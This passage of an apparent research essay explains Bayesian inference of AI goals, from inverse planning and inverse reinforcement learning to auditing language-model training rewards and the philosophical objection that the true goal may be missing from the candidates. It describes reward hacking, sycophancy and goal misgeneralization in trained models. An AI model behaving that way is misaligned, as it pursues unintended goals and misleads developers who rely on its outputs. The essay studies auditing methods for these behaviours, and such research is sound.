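Bayesian goal attribution also starts from a fixed set of candidates, but it ranks them by probability. The ranking takes prior knowledge into account and shows how much uncertainty remains.

### The formula

Let D be a record of *n* choices, in which the system took action *a*₁ in situation *s*₁, action *a*₂ in situation *s*₂, and so on. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a candidate R after this evidence, which is called the posterior:

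P(R | D) = P(R) · P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, R) · … · P(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave R before seeing any behaviour. The factors after it make up the likelihood. Each is the probability of an observed action under the behavioural model if R is the goal. Multiplying them assumes that each choice depends only on the goal and the current situation. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. If the model assumed perfect optimality, a single mistake by the system would permanently reduce the true goal's probability to zero, so Bayesian methods usually use the noisy model.

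In the forked levels with β = 2, the agent takes the branch it prefers about 88 per cent of the time. Each trip to the coin therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "seeks the coin" by about 7.4, and each trip to the exit divides them by the same number. An observer who initially gave "seeks the coin" a 1 per cent probability reaches about 80 per cent after three trips to the coin in a row. After 40 trips to the coin and 10 to the exit, the odds have grown by a factor of about 10²⁶, so it hardly matters whether the observer began at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

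### Reading goals from movement

Psychologists have used this calculation as a theory of how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker may think that she is behaving erratically, has changed her mind, or has just finished one errand and is off to the next. The paper proposes that people reach such explanations by running a model of planning in reverse. They expect others to pursue their goals fairly efficiently, so they look for a goal that would make the observed actions efficient.

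To test this, they showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes towards goal objects. In their model, a figure can stay still or move one square in any of eight directions. It incurs a penalty of 1 for standing still or taking a straight step, and √2 for a diagonal step, until it reaches its goal. An efficient figure therefore takes the shortest route, but the noisy model allows some detours.

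Suppose object A is five squares north of the figure and object B is five squares east, with no walls in between. A step north begins the shortest route to A but makes the route to B about 1.4 squares longer. With β = 2, the figure is about 17 times as likely to take that step if it is heading for A than if it is heading for B. A step north-east would lengthen both routes equally, so it would not change the onlooker's odds.

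People judged the figure's goal while it was still moving in one experiment, its goal at an earlier point in another, and what it would do next in the third. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with several versions of the model that differed only in the prior over goals. Some versions gave the figure one fixed goal, some let the goal change on the way, and some allowed subgoals. A path that doubles back helps to tell these versions apart. If the figure had one goal throughout, the steps before the turn were probably mistakes, but if its goal could change, they may have been sensible. In the limiting case, the goal can change freely at every step, so only the latest movement counts. Baker and colleagues used this case as a simple rule of thumb to compare with the other versions.

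Baker and colleagues concluded that people's judgements in these mazes resemble approximately rational inference, and that people are flexible about the kinds of goal they attribute. However, the experiments measured how well the models agreed with human onlookers and did not test whether the onlookers were right. The paper also acknowledges that many goals fit any short path, so the inference needs strong assumptions about what goals an agent might have. The researchers supplied these assumptions by choosing the objects in the maze and the kinds of goal each version of the model allowed.

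### From destinations to rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), apply the same formula to reward functions. Their candidates are all the ways of assigning a reward, up to some maximum size, to each of the N states of a known environment. They assume that the observed agent is trying to maximise its total reward rather than exploring, and that its policy doesn't change. A system that has finished training fits these assumptions better than one that is still learning.

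The prior can express the observer's expectations about rewards. If most states probably don't matter, the observer can use a distribution that peaks at zero. If the task is to reach one of a few destinations, a distribution with peaks at low and high rewards suits it better. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir built a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it makes little difference whether a door is locked.

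They also proved that when Ng and Russell's algorithm receives a complete and optimal policy, it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which peaks at zero. The algorithm's rule for choosing among rewards that fit is therefore equivalent to a prior, although nobody had presented it as one.

The most probable reward can be unrepresentative, because the posterior often has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of all candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. They prove that someone acting on the agent's behalf minimises the expected loss by doing what is best for this average reward. The average is less useful for explaining the agent's behaviour. If the posterior is split evenly between an agent that values only the coin and one that values only the exit, the average reward gives half a point to each and so describes an agent that values both,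 which has zero probability under the posterior.

Computing the posterior exactly is usually too hard, so their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the observed agents fell somewhat short of optimal because their training had stopped early or they planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than the estimates from Ng and Russell's algorithm. The true rewards had the same form as the candidates, one number for each state, so the simulations did not test the method on goals of any other form.

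### When the posterior settles on the truth

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, under a uniform prior and a suitable limit on the size of rewards, their random walk approaches the posterior quickly. That theorem is about computing the posterior, not about whether the posterior approaches the true reward. A standard result in Bayesian statistics, known as consistency, covers the latter. For a finite list of goals, the posterior probability of the true goal tends to 1 as observations accumulate, except in a set of cases with total probability zero, provided that:

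- the prior gives the true goal a probability above zero;
- the behavioural model gives the correct probabilities for the system's actions under that goal;
- the observations keep distinguishing the true goal from every other candidate.

Each observed action multiplies the odds of the true goal R* against a rival R by P(*a* | *s*, R*) / P(*a* | *s*, R). If the two goals give the actions in a situation different probabilities, the logarithm of this ratio is positive on average, because the actions come from R*. The logarithm of the odds then grows roughly in proportion to the number of such observations and eventually outweighs any prior disadvantage. In the forked levels with β = 2, it grows by about 1.5 per level on average, so ten levels typically multiply the odds by about four million. In the original training levels the ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at their prior value.

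With infinitely many candidates, as when rewards can take any value in a range, each single reward usually has a prior probability of zero. The first condition then becomes that every small region around the true reward has a positive prior probability. If this and some further technical conditions hold, the posterior concentrates in ever smaller regions around the true reward. If several rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, the posterior concentrates on the whole group, and their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate analysed therefore remains, and only the prior can resolve it. If the prior rules out the true goal, no evidence can make it probable, and the posterior may concentrate just as strongly on a false candidate.

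### Recovering a language model's training reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. This process lacks a reward, so developers often supply one through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict which responses people prefer and then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. Researchers can test goal inference by training a language model with a reward they know and then trying to recover that reward from its output.

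Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then fitted a new reward function to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. The function was a weighted sum of numbers from a frozen language model's internal representation of the text. It classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. These are good results, but the researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the method only had to find toxicity among the available features, not discover that toxicity was what the training had changed.

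This method isn't Bayesian, but its results show why a single inferred reward function can mislead. The 60 passes of fitting for the smaller model produced 60 different reward functions. Among eight that classified sentences about equally well, some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a developer can choose whichever version suits the next training run. But an investigator who wants to know the original model's goal can't choose among them on that basis.

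### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, keep a probability distribution over all the rewards in their class. They again started with a baseline language model and trained a copy, which they call the expert, to avoid toxic language. The prompts came from a collection known for provoking toxic text. Both models continued each prompt by about 20 tokens, giving a pair of completions, *o*⁺ from the expert and *o*⁻ from the baseline.

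The candidate rewards are weighted sums of fixed text features:

R(*o*) = θ₁*x*₁(*o*) + θ₂*x*₂(*o*) + … + θ_d*x*_d(*o*)

The features *x*₁ to *x*_d come from the language model's own internal representation of the text, which the researchers froze before the inference began. Only the weights θ are unknown. The prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, so no feature starts out as more important than any other. The behavioural model gives the probability that the expert's completion is preferred to the baseline's:

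P(*o*⁺ preferred to *o*⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(*o*⁺) − R(*o*⁻)]))

This is the noisy choice model for two options, with α in place of β. The expert wrote one completion and the baseline wrote the other, and the researchers treat this as a noisy sign that the expert prefers its own, although it was never given a choice between the two. The inferred reward therefore describes what training changed. Anything the two models do equally well, such as writing grammatical English, largely cancels out.

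The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They divide the pairs into five equal batches and update in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. Because the approximation treats the weights as independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances. A lower value means a smaller region of plausible weights.

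For a language model with about one billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, this measure was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a fit in a single round. The difference looks large partly because the measure adds up small changes over many weights. With 2,000 weights, for example, it would mean that the variance of each was about 30 per cent lower on average. The cause of the difference is also unclear, because Bou and colleagues do not say whether the single-round fit used all the data. If it used one batch, the comparison mostly shows that more data narrow the posterior. If it used all the data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation or the longer fitting. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior in both fits, because it multiplies the same likelihoods whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. Accuracy on the pairs was about 75 per cent with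 five rounds and 76 per cent with one, so the narrower posterior was no better at telling the expert's completions from the baseline's.

The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text more clearly in larger models. The effect size (the gap between the average rewards of the two kinds of text, divided by the rewards' typical spread) rose from 1.325 in the one-billion-parameter model to 1.821 in the eight-billion-parameter model. The chance that a random non-toxic text outscored a random toxic one rose from 83 to 92 per cent. Size made much less difference when Bou and colleagues repeated the procedure with helpfulness as the training reward, with accuracy on the pairs rising only from 72.5 to 72.9 per cent. Helpfulness may be harder to express as a weighted sum of features of the response because it depends on how the response relates to the request, whereas toxicity often shows in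 individual words.

The posterior can also flag text for which the inferred reward is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the posterior's uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected completions much better than a toxicity score did (0.86 to 0.88 against 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Across texts, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. Such a high correlation is largely expected, because the variance of R(*o*) is the sum of each squared feature multiplied by the variance of its weight. Since the researchers had centred the features on the training average, the variance almost has to grow as a text moves away from that average. The uncertainty can therefore identify text with unusual features, but it doesn't reflect anything the features leave out.

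The most informative test was to retrain the baseline model with the inferred reward in place of the toxicity classifier. Using the average reward from the first round led to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. An inferred reward can rank ordinary completions reasonably well and still fail once a training algorithm searches for text that maximises it. This is a practical case of the ambiguity discussed in the previous section. The pairs probably contained very little gibberish, so they gave little information about how low its reward should be.

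Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum over frozen features is restrictive for complex behaviour, and that poor features can hide the structure of a task. They also note that they used a classifier in place of the true reward and tested only small and medium-sized models. They suggest richer, non-linear classes of rewards and priors that favour using few features. Either would change which goals the method can return or tends to favour, but someone would still have to choose the class of rewards before inference begins.

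### Parameters fixed by a theory

The weights in the Alignment Auditor belong to unnamed features, so a person cannot identify the goal just by reading them. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a few parameters that already have a meaning. These come from a 2020 model of polite speech by Erica Yoon and others, which psychologists had tested on people.

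In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it at one to five stars, and the baker asks how it tasted. The language model chooses what to say from eight options, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The cognitive model scores each option *u* as a weighted sum:

U(*u*) = ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · self-presentation

Informativeness is higher the more likely a listener is to infer the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener would infer. Self-presentation is higher the better the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. That balance and the amount of noise in the speaker's choice of remark are also parameters. Calling a one-star cake "amazing" scores well on kindness and badly on informativeness. People asked to be both kind and informative tended to say something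 indirect, such as "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues gave the parameters a uniform prior and computed their posterior from the models' answers. When they told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative rather than kind, or the reverse, the inferred parameters moved in the expected direction, and by more than they did in people. The inferred parameters also predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. But random parameters are a weak baseline, and a comparison with a rival theory that has different goals would have better tested whether these three goals are the right ones.

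The researchers could also use these few parameters to describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which the original theory didn't name. They proposed that it would appear as high weight on self-presentation, low weight on actually being informative or kind, and a projected balance that favours kindness. They found this pattern when they told the models to make people feel good. This is a new combination of existing parameters, so it still lies within the candidate class. If a model chose its words to prolong the conversation, for example, the method could only represent that as a mixture of the three listed goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the goals that best describe language models.

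### What a known reward can check

The five studies fixed different things in advance, and they also judged their answers by different standards.

| Study | Settled before the inference | Standard for judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Goal objects, kinds of goal, cost of each move | Judgements of human onlookers |
| Ramachandran and Amir | States, one reward per state, how the environment works | True rewards of simulated agents |
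| Joselowitz and colleagues | Toxicity as the contrast, text features, a linear reward | Toxicity labels and the known training reward |
| Bou and colleagues | Prompts, text features, a linear reward, a normal prior | Known training reward, for toxicity or helpfulness |
| Murthy and colleagues | Eight remarks, three goals, a uniform prior | Held-back answers and goals stated in the prompt |

Comparing an inferred reward with a known training reward is a test that the inference procedure could fail. A weighted sum of a language model's internal features need not rank texts much as a separate toxicity classifier does, and training on that sum need not reduce toxicity. The comparison shows that the procedure can work when the candidate class contains something close to the training reward and the prompts elicit behavior that reflects it.

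It does not show that the trained model's goal is the training reward, since the two can differ, as in the coin example. A model trained against a toxicity classifier might have learned to avoid swear words or angry subjects instead. On prompts where doing so also keeps toxicity low, all three goals would produce similar completions, and the inferred reward would agree with the classifier whichever goal the model had learned. To tell the goals apart, researchers would need prompts that invite a polite insult or a friendly remark containing a swear word. If the inferred reward then disagreed with the classifier, they would still have to work out whether the inference had failed or the model had learned a different goal.

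Tests on a known reward also cannot show that the method would find a goal nobody suspected. In both studies of toxicity, the researchers chose prompts or example sentences with toxicity in mind and then checked the result against toxicity scores. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone examining an unfamiliar model to choose prompts that capture "the property of interest", which requires the investigator to already have a property in mind.

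## The objection that the true goal may not be among the candidates

Ranking a fixed set of goals shows which of them best explains the system's behaviour, but not whether any of them is the system's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian attribution both assume that one of them is. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such an assumption is justified.

### The best of a bad lot

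Suppose a man hears scratching in his wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He considers three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank on him, he is hallucinating and losing his memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. He hasn't considered a mouse, so the prank is the best explanation he has, and by the textbook rule he should believe it. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts this example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who raised the objection in 1989.

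Van Fraassen argued that we can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false. A comparison among rivals can't support that unless the reasoner already thinks that the truth is probably on the list. In terms of probability, let E be the evidence, H₁ the best candidate, and L the claim that the list contains the truth. Then

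P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁ | E, L) · P(L | E)

Bayesian goal attribution computes only the first factor on the right. If that factor is 0.99 but the list has only a 30 per cent chance of containing the true goal, the best candidate has a probability of about 30 per cent. The odds of the coin against the exit compare those two goals only with each other, however much the forked levels raise them.

Van Fraassen thought the second factor was usually small, because many theories that nobody has formulated would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one, and since they contradict one another, most of them must be false. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven et al., 1997), a later paper that van Fraassen co-wrote, adds that the argument would hold even if the best explanation of the evidence were generally true. People choose among the explanations they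 have come up with, and the best one may not be among them. To assume that it usually is, we would have to credit ourselves with a special talent for finding it. Peirce thought people had such a talent, which he called insight, but van Fraassen saw no reason to expect it.

### Replies to van Fraassen

One of Peter Lipton's two replies in 1993 was to compare a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén answers that any explanation would come out ahead in this comparison. In a ransacked house, for example, a break-in explains the broken lock and the missing valuables, while the bare claim that nobody broke in explains neither.

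Lipton's other reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Scientists rely on background beliefs to rank theories, and if those beliefs were false, they would often rank a worse theory above a better one. So if their rankings are reliable, their background beliefs must be largely true. Those beliefs were once new theories, which scientists proposed and ranked in the same way, so scientists must often have had the truth, or something close to it, among their candidates.

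Dellsén objects that this argument uses "reliable" in two senses. Rankers who are reliable in the sense that they follow the evidence may still have false background beliefs, because evidence can be misleading. The other sense requires rankers to put the theory closer to the truth first, and scientists are not reliable in that sense. For example, the geologists who first assessed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift ranked it below the view that continents do not move, and were arguably right to, given their evidence. The evidence that reversed the ranking arrived only in the 1950s and 1960s. Van Fraassen needs to grant reliability only in the first sense, so his argument survives.

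Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection concerns the inputs to a form of inference and is no reason to reject the form itself. Inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A" can also lead to a false conclusion when a premise is false, and nobody rejects it for that. Dellsén replies that the man with the missing cheese reaches an improbable conclusion without any false premises. He did hear scratching, and the prank is the best of the explanations he thought of. Schupbach sometimes suggests that a fair test should assume that the list contains a true hypothesis. But if we likewise assumed that at least one of a source's claims was true, we would be justified in trusting its latest claim even if all its earlier ones had turned out false.

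Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Lipton, for example, requires that the best explanation also be good enough, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we still lack a criterion for "good enough". Davey (2024) argues in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* that a minimum standard of plausibility would not suffice anyway. He imagines finding a mess in his kitchen while he is angry with one of his two roommates. That roommate is a perfectly plausible culprit, and in his anger he never thinks of the other one. Requiring him to think of seven explanations first would not help, since his anger could still keep him from thinking of the important one.

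Davey's own version requires, among other things, a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those easily available, including any that people would think of in a calmer moment or hear from a knowledgeable friend. This restricts the rule to a fairly late stage of an inquiry, when people already know the subject well. Dellsén prefers a weaker conclusion, that we should adopt the best available hypothesis as a working hypothesis and investigate it further. This brings the rule back towards Peirce's view.

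### Alternatives that nobody conceived

Van Fraassen argued that the truth could be missing from the list of candidates. Kyle Stanford, in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, argued from the history of science that it often has been. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and their successors replaced it with one that nobody had conceived at the time, even though the earlier evidence would have supported the new theory about as well. His main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the child. On Stanford's reading, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded that today's scientists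 are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

Michael Devitt replied that scientific methods have improved so much that past failures are a poor guide to the present. Anjan Chakravartty replied that an unconceived theory does little harm if it keeps the parts of the current theory that we have most reason to believe. Both replies depend on a mature science with a record of success.

In 2015 Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proposed the no-alternatives argument. If capable people have searched hard for a rival to a theory and found none, their failure is some evidence that few rivals exist, and therefore some evidence for the theory. They proved this in a Bayesian model under fairly weak conditions, but the support can be tiny, since the search may have failed only because the problem is hard.

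As a simplified example, suppose we think a theory is equally likely to have an adequate rival or not, and that a search would miss an existing rival with probability *m*. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there is no rival is 1/(1 + *m*). This probability rises from 50 to 83 per cent if *m* is 0.2, but only to 53 per cent if *m* is 0.9.

### Which replies carry over to trained systems

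Lipton's second reply is more convincing when applied to people guessing one another's goals than when applied to science. People have similar bodies, similar needs and a long shared history, and each has spent a lifetime making such guesses and finding out whether they were right. Someone who sees a stranger running after a bus doesn't need to worry that the stranger's goal is one no human has ever conceived. Observers of trained systems have no comparable history to draw on. Language models learn from human writing, which may make some of their tendencies easier to describe in familiar terms. But developers then adjust the models by reinforcement learning, and what the models learn from a score may not match any human motive.

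Knowing how developers trained the system can help an observer list candidate goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect that when a system learns an unintended goal, it will be one that correlated with the reward in training and was easier to learn than the intended goal. It might involve simpler features, for example, or give the system something to pursue more often. These expectations don't show that the list is complete, because any number of goals correlate with the reward in training.

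Schupbach's reply applies fully here, but it does not help the observer. The consistency theorem for Bayesian attribution is valid whether or not the true goal is among the candidates, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know whether it is. Davey's requirement also applies, and it is demanding. Researchers might meet it for an agent in a small maze, but for a large language model they would have to argue that they already know the subject well enough to have considered every goal within easy reach.

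Dellsén's proposal applies unchanged, so the observer can treat the best candidate goal as the one to test next, although a developer would usually like to conclude more than that. The no-alternatives argument also applies if researchers can estimate *m*. They have an advantage over physicists in estimating it, because they can train systems to have known goals and count how often investigators miss them.

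Stanford's historical argument has no direct counterpart for trained systems because their history is so short. But his explanation of the failures, that people miss hypotheses their existing ideas do not suggest, still applies. For a particular system, the risk that the true goal is not among the candidates depends on several assumptions that come with a fixed candidate class and that researchers seldom state.

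### Assumption: the true goal, or an equivalent one, is on the list

The coin example is a simplified version of an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, in which it runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. An observer choosing between the candidates "seeks the coin" and "seeks the end of the level" would soon be almost certain of the second.

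A further test showed that this would have been a mistake. The agent had learned through two connected components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, the actor took it through and kept going right, as "move right" predicts and "reach the end of the level" does not.

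The researchers discovered the difference because they had already thought of a rival goal. They acknowledged that other goals might explain the behaviour, such as running towards a tall, left-facing wall, and built a test to distinguish that goal from moving right. The same test can't distinguish moving right from getting as far as possible from the starting point, because both predict that the agent will go through the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases in which the line was in its way. They concluded that it generalised by colour rather than shape, the two possibilities they had tested.

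Later work confirmed the basic result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun experiment, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels also learned the wrong goal. Researchers can prevent the error in this game by varying the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But to do this, researchers must first notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. *CoinRun* also reports success with its own method, in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information from them.

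### Assumption: the description contains what the system responds to

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

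The game displays the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally became distracted by these icons and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

An observer would naturally describe the state of this game by the positions of the agent, the remaining keys and the chests, and the number of keys the agent holds. That description places nothing in the top right corner, so a method that uses it would have to attribute the agent's behaviour to random error or a preference for that part of the maze. If the programmers then moved the icons to the bottom left, the method would predict no change, but the agent would probably follow the icons because it receives an image of the whole screen, in which a picture of a key looks much like a key.

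The observer can avoid this by using the raw image as the state, as the agent does, but a finer description requires much more data.

### Assumption: the system has a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning can't reveal that a system has no goal, because the all-zero reward fits any behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we describe something as having goals when this makes its behaviour easier to predict than a mechanical description would. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't make its fall easier to predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heats when the room is too cold" and "tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple.

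Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two families of explanations for a path through a small grid. A "device" reacts according to a table that gives an action for each combination of its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such tables. An "agent" heads for one of four coloured balloons by a shortest route, with occasional errors. Each family receives a prior probability of one half, so

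P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)]

where each probability on the right is an average over the members of the family.

When the object moved straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. They still favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because simple reactions can't easily explain even a roundabout route to a place so hard to reach. For an object running in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. The odds also favoured a device when the object turned whenever it met a wall.

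Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say this last object wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation compared the object only with agents that want balloons. A system whose goal is not listed can therefore appear to have no goal. Their framework allows much larger sets of goals, in principle even every computable reward function, though nobody could carry out that calculation in full.

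Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison to define goal misgeneralization. The system must earn little of the intended reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable if it is an agent than if it is a device. They applied this test in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. It classified a policy that went to the goal's old location as an agent, and one that got stuck after its starting point changed as a device. They concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals for realistic systems.

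### Assumption: the system has one stable goal

One of the paths that Orseau and colleagues examined starts towards one balloon, then turns and ends at another. If an agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the odds would be about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device, because the path is a terrible route to any one balloon. When they allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. Both calculations used the same four balloons as goals and differed only in whether a sequence of goals counted as a candidate.

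An observer who forgets this possibility may also infer a single goal that the system never had. Suppose the agent in the forked levels seeks the coin early in each session and the exit later. If the observer pools the choices and finds an even split, the agent seems indifferent between the two, as in the blue lamp example, even though each choice was predictable. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic also fit different goals at the same time, so the goal an observer attributes to the agent may depend on which component the observer examines.

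### Assumption: the observer knows which options the system had

A choice is evidence about a system's goal only relative to the other options the system could have taken. In the forked levels, three trips to the coin raised the probability of "seeks the coin" from 1 to about 80 per cent. But if the exit's branch begins with a ledge that the agent never learned to jump, the agent would take the coin's branch whatever its goal. The three trips would then be no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 1 per cent. The observer can make this mistake even if the list of goals and the assumption of noisy choice are both correct.

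*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mistake in robots that infer what people want. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

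In the noisy model, the probability of choosing an option is exp(β · its reward) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available options. Adding or removing options changes that sum, and therefore which goals the choice supports.

To measure the effect, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route through a 20-by-20 grid. The true goal combined a reward for reaching one corner, a weight for touching lava and a weight for each step taken, and the robot had to infer the last two. The true weights were always among its candidates. The person picked the best route from one set of options, but the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. Freedman and colleagues considered only cases where the robot's set included the chosen route, since a route outside that set would reveal the mistake at once.

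They then calculated the robot's regret, which is the true reward it loses by acting on its mistaken inference instead of the one it would have made from the correct set. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. They sorted the errors by whether the person could have chosen the best route in either set and how the two sets overlapped, and simulated 24 cases of each kind.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Robot's assumed options, compared with the real ones | Mean regret |
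|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing, none added | 0.04 |
| Yes | All real options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | All real options, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best route, the errors did almost no harm on average. Leaving out real options made the robot overconfident, and adding unreal ones made it underconfident by exactly the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors must cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the robot assumes, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. In single cases, the effect of the errors ranged widely on both sides of zero.

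The severe errors occurred when the person could not choose the best route and the robot also overlooked some of the routes the person had rejected. In one case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set of options left out the worse route but included several shorter ones with less lava. The person's route was the longest in that set and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. The highest regret in this group was 24.7, although the median was zero, as it was for every kind of error.

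The simulations drew the sets of options at random, which Freedman and colleagues admit is unrealistic, so they added a case in which the person makes a recognisably human mistake. Because the task has a "goal", the person considers only routes that end at it and overlooks a lava-free route that ends elsewhere. The robot assumes that the person considered that route and rejected it, and its regret is 0.666.

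Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the severe errors less likely. This advice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the shopper's robot goes wrong by assuming one pack too many. It is also harder to apply to trained systems. A person who overlooked the cheaper peanuts can say so when asked, but an observer has to find out by experiment which actions a trained system can take and which differences between them it can detect.

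## The case for generating goals as part of the inference

An observer whose list of candidates lacks the true goal could still find it by generating new candidates during the inference. This is creative abduction, and on the generative reading of Peirce, the word "abduction" should refer only to this. But many philosophers have held that reasoning begins only once someone has a hypothesis, and that coming up with one is a matter of psychology or luck. If they are right, generating candidates can't be a step in the inference, and researchers can only hope that someone thinks of good ones.

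### Whether producing a hypothesis can be an inference

As Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958, Peirce's schema can't be the source of a hypothesis A, because its second step, "If A were true, C would be a matter of course", already contains A. Peirce had noticed this himself, and Yu and Zenker quote his remark that nobody can abductively conjecture A "until its entire content is already present in the premiss".

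Frankfurt also considered a more modest reading, in which abduction only picks out hypotheses worth examining. He rejected it because infinitely many hypotheses account for any fact, so this filter would remove too few to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so perhaps only a handful would pass. That may make the filter useful, but it doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from.

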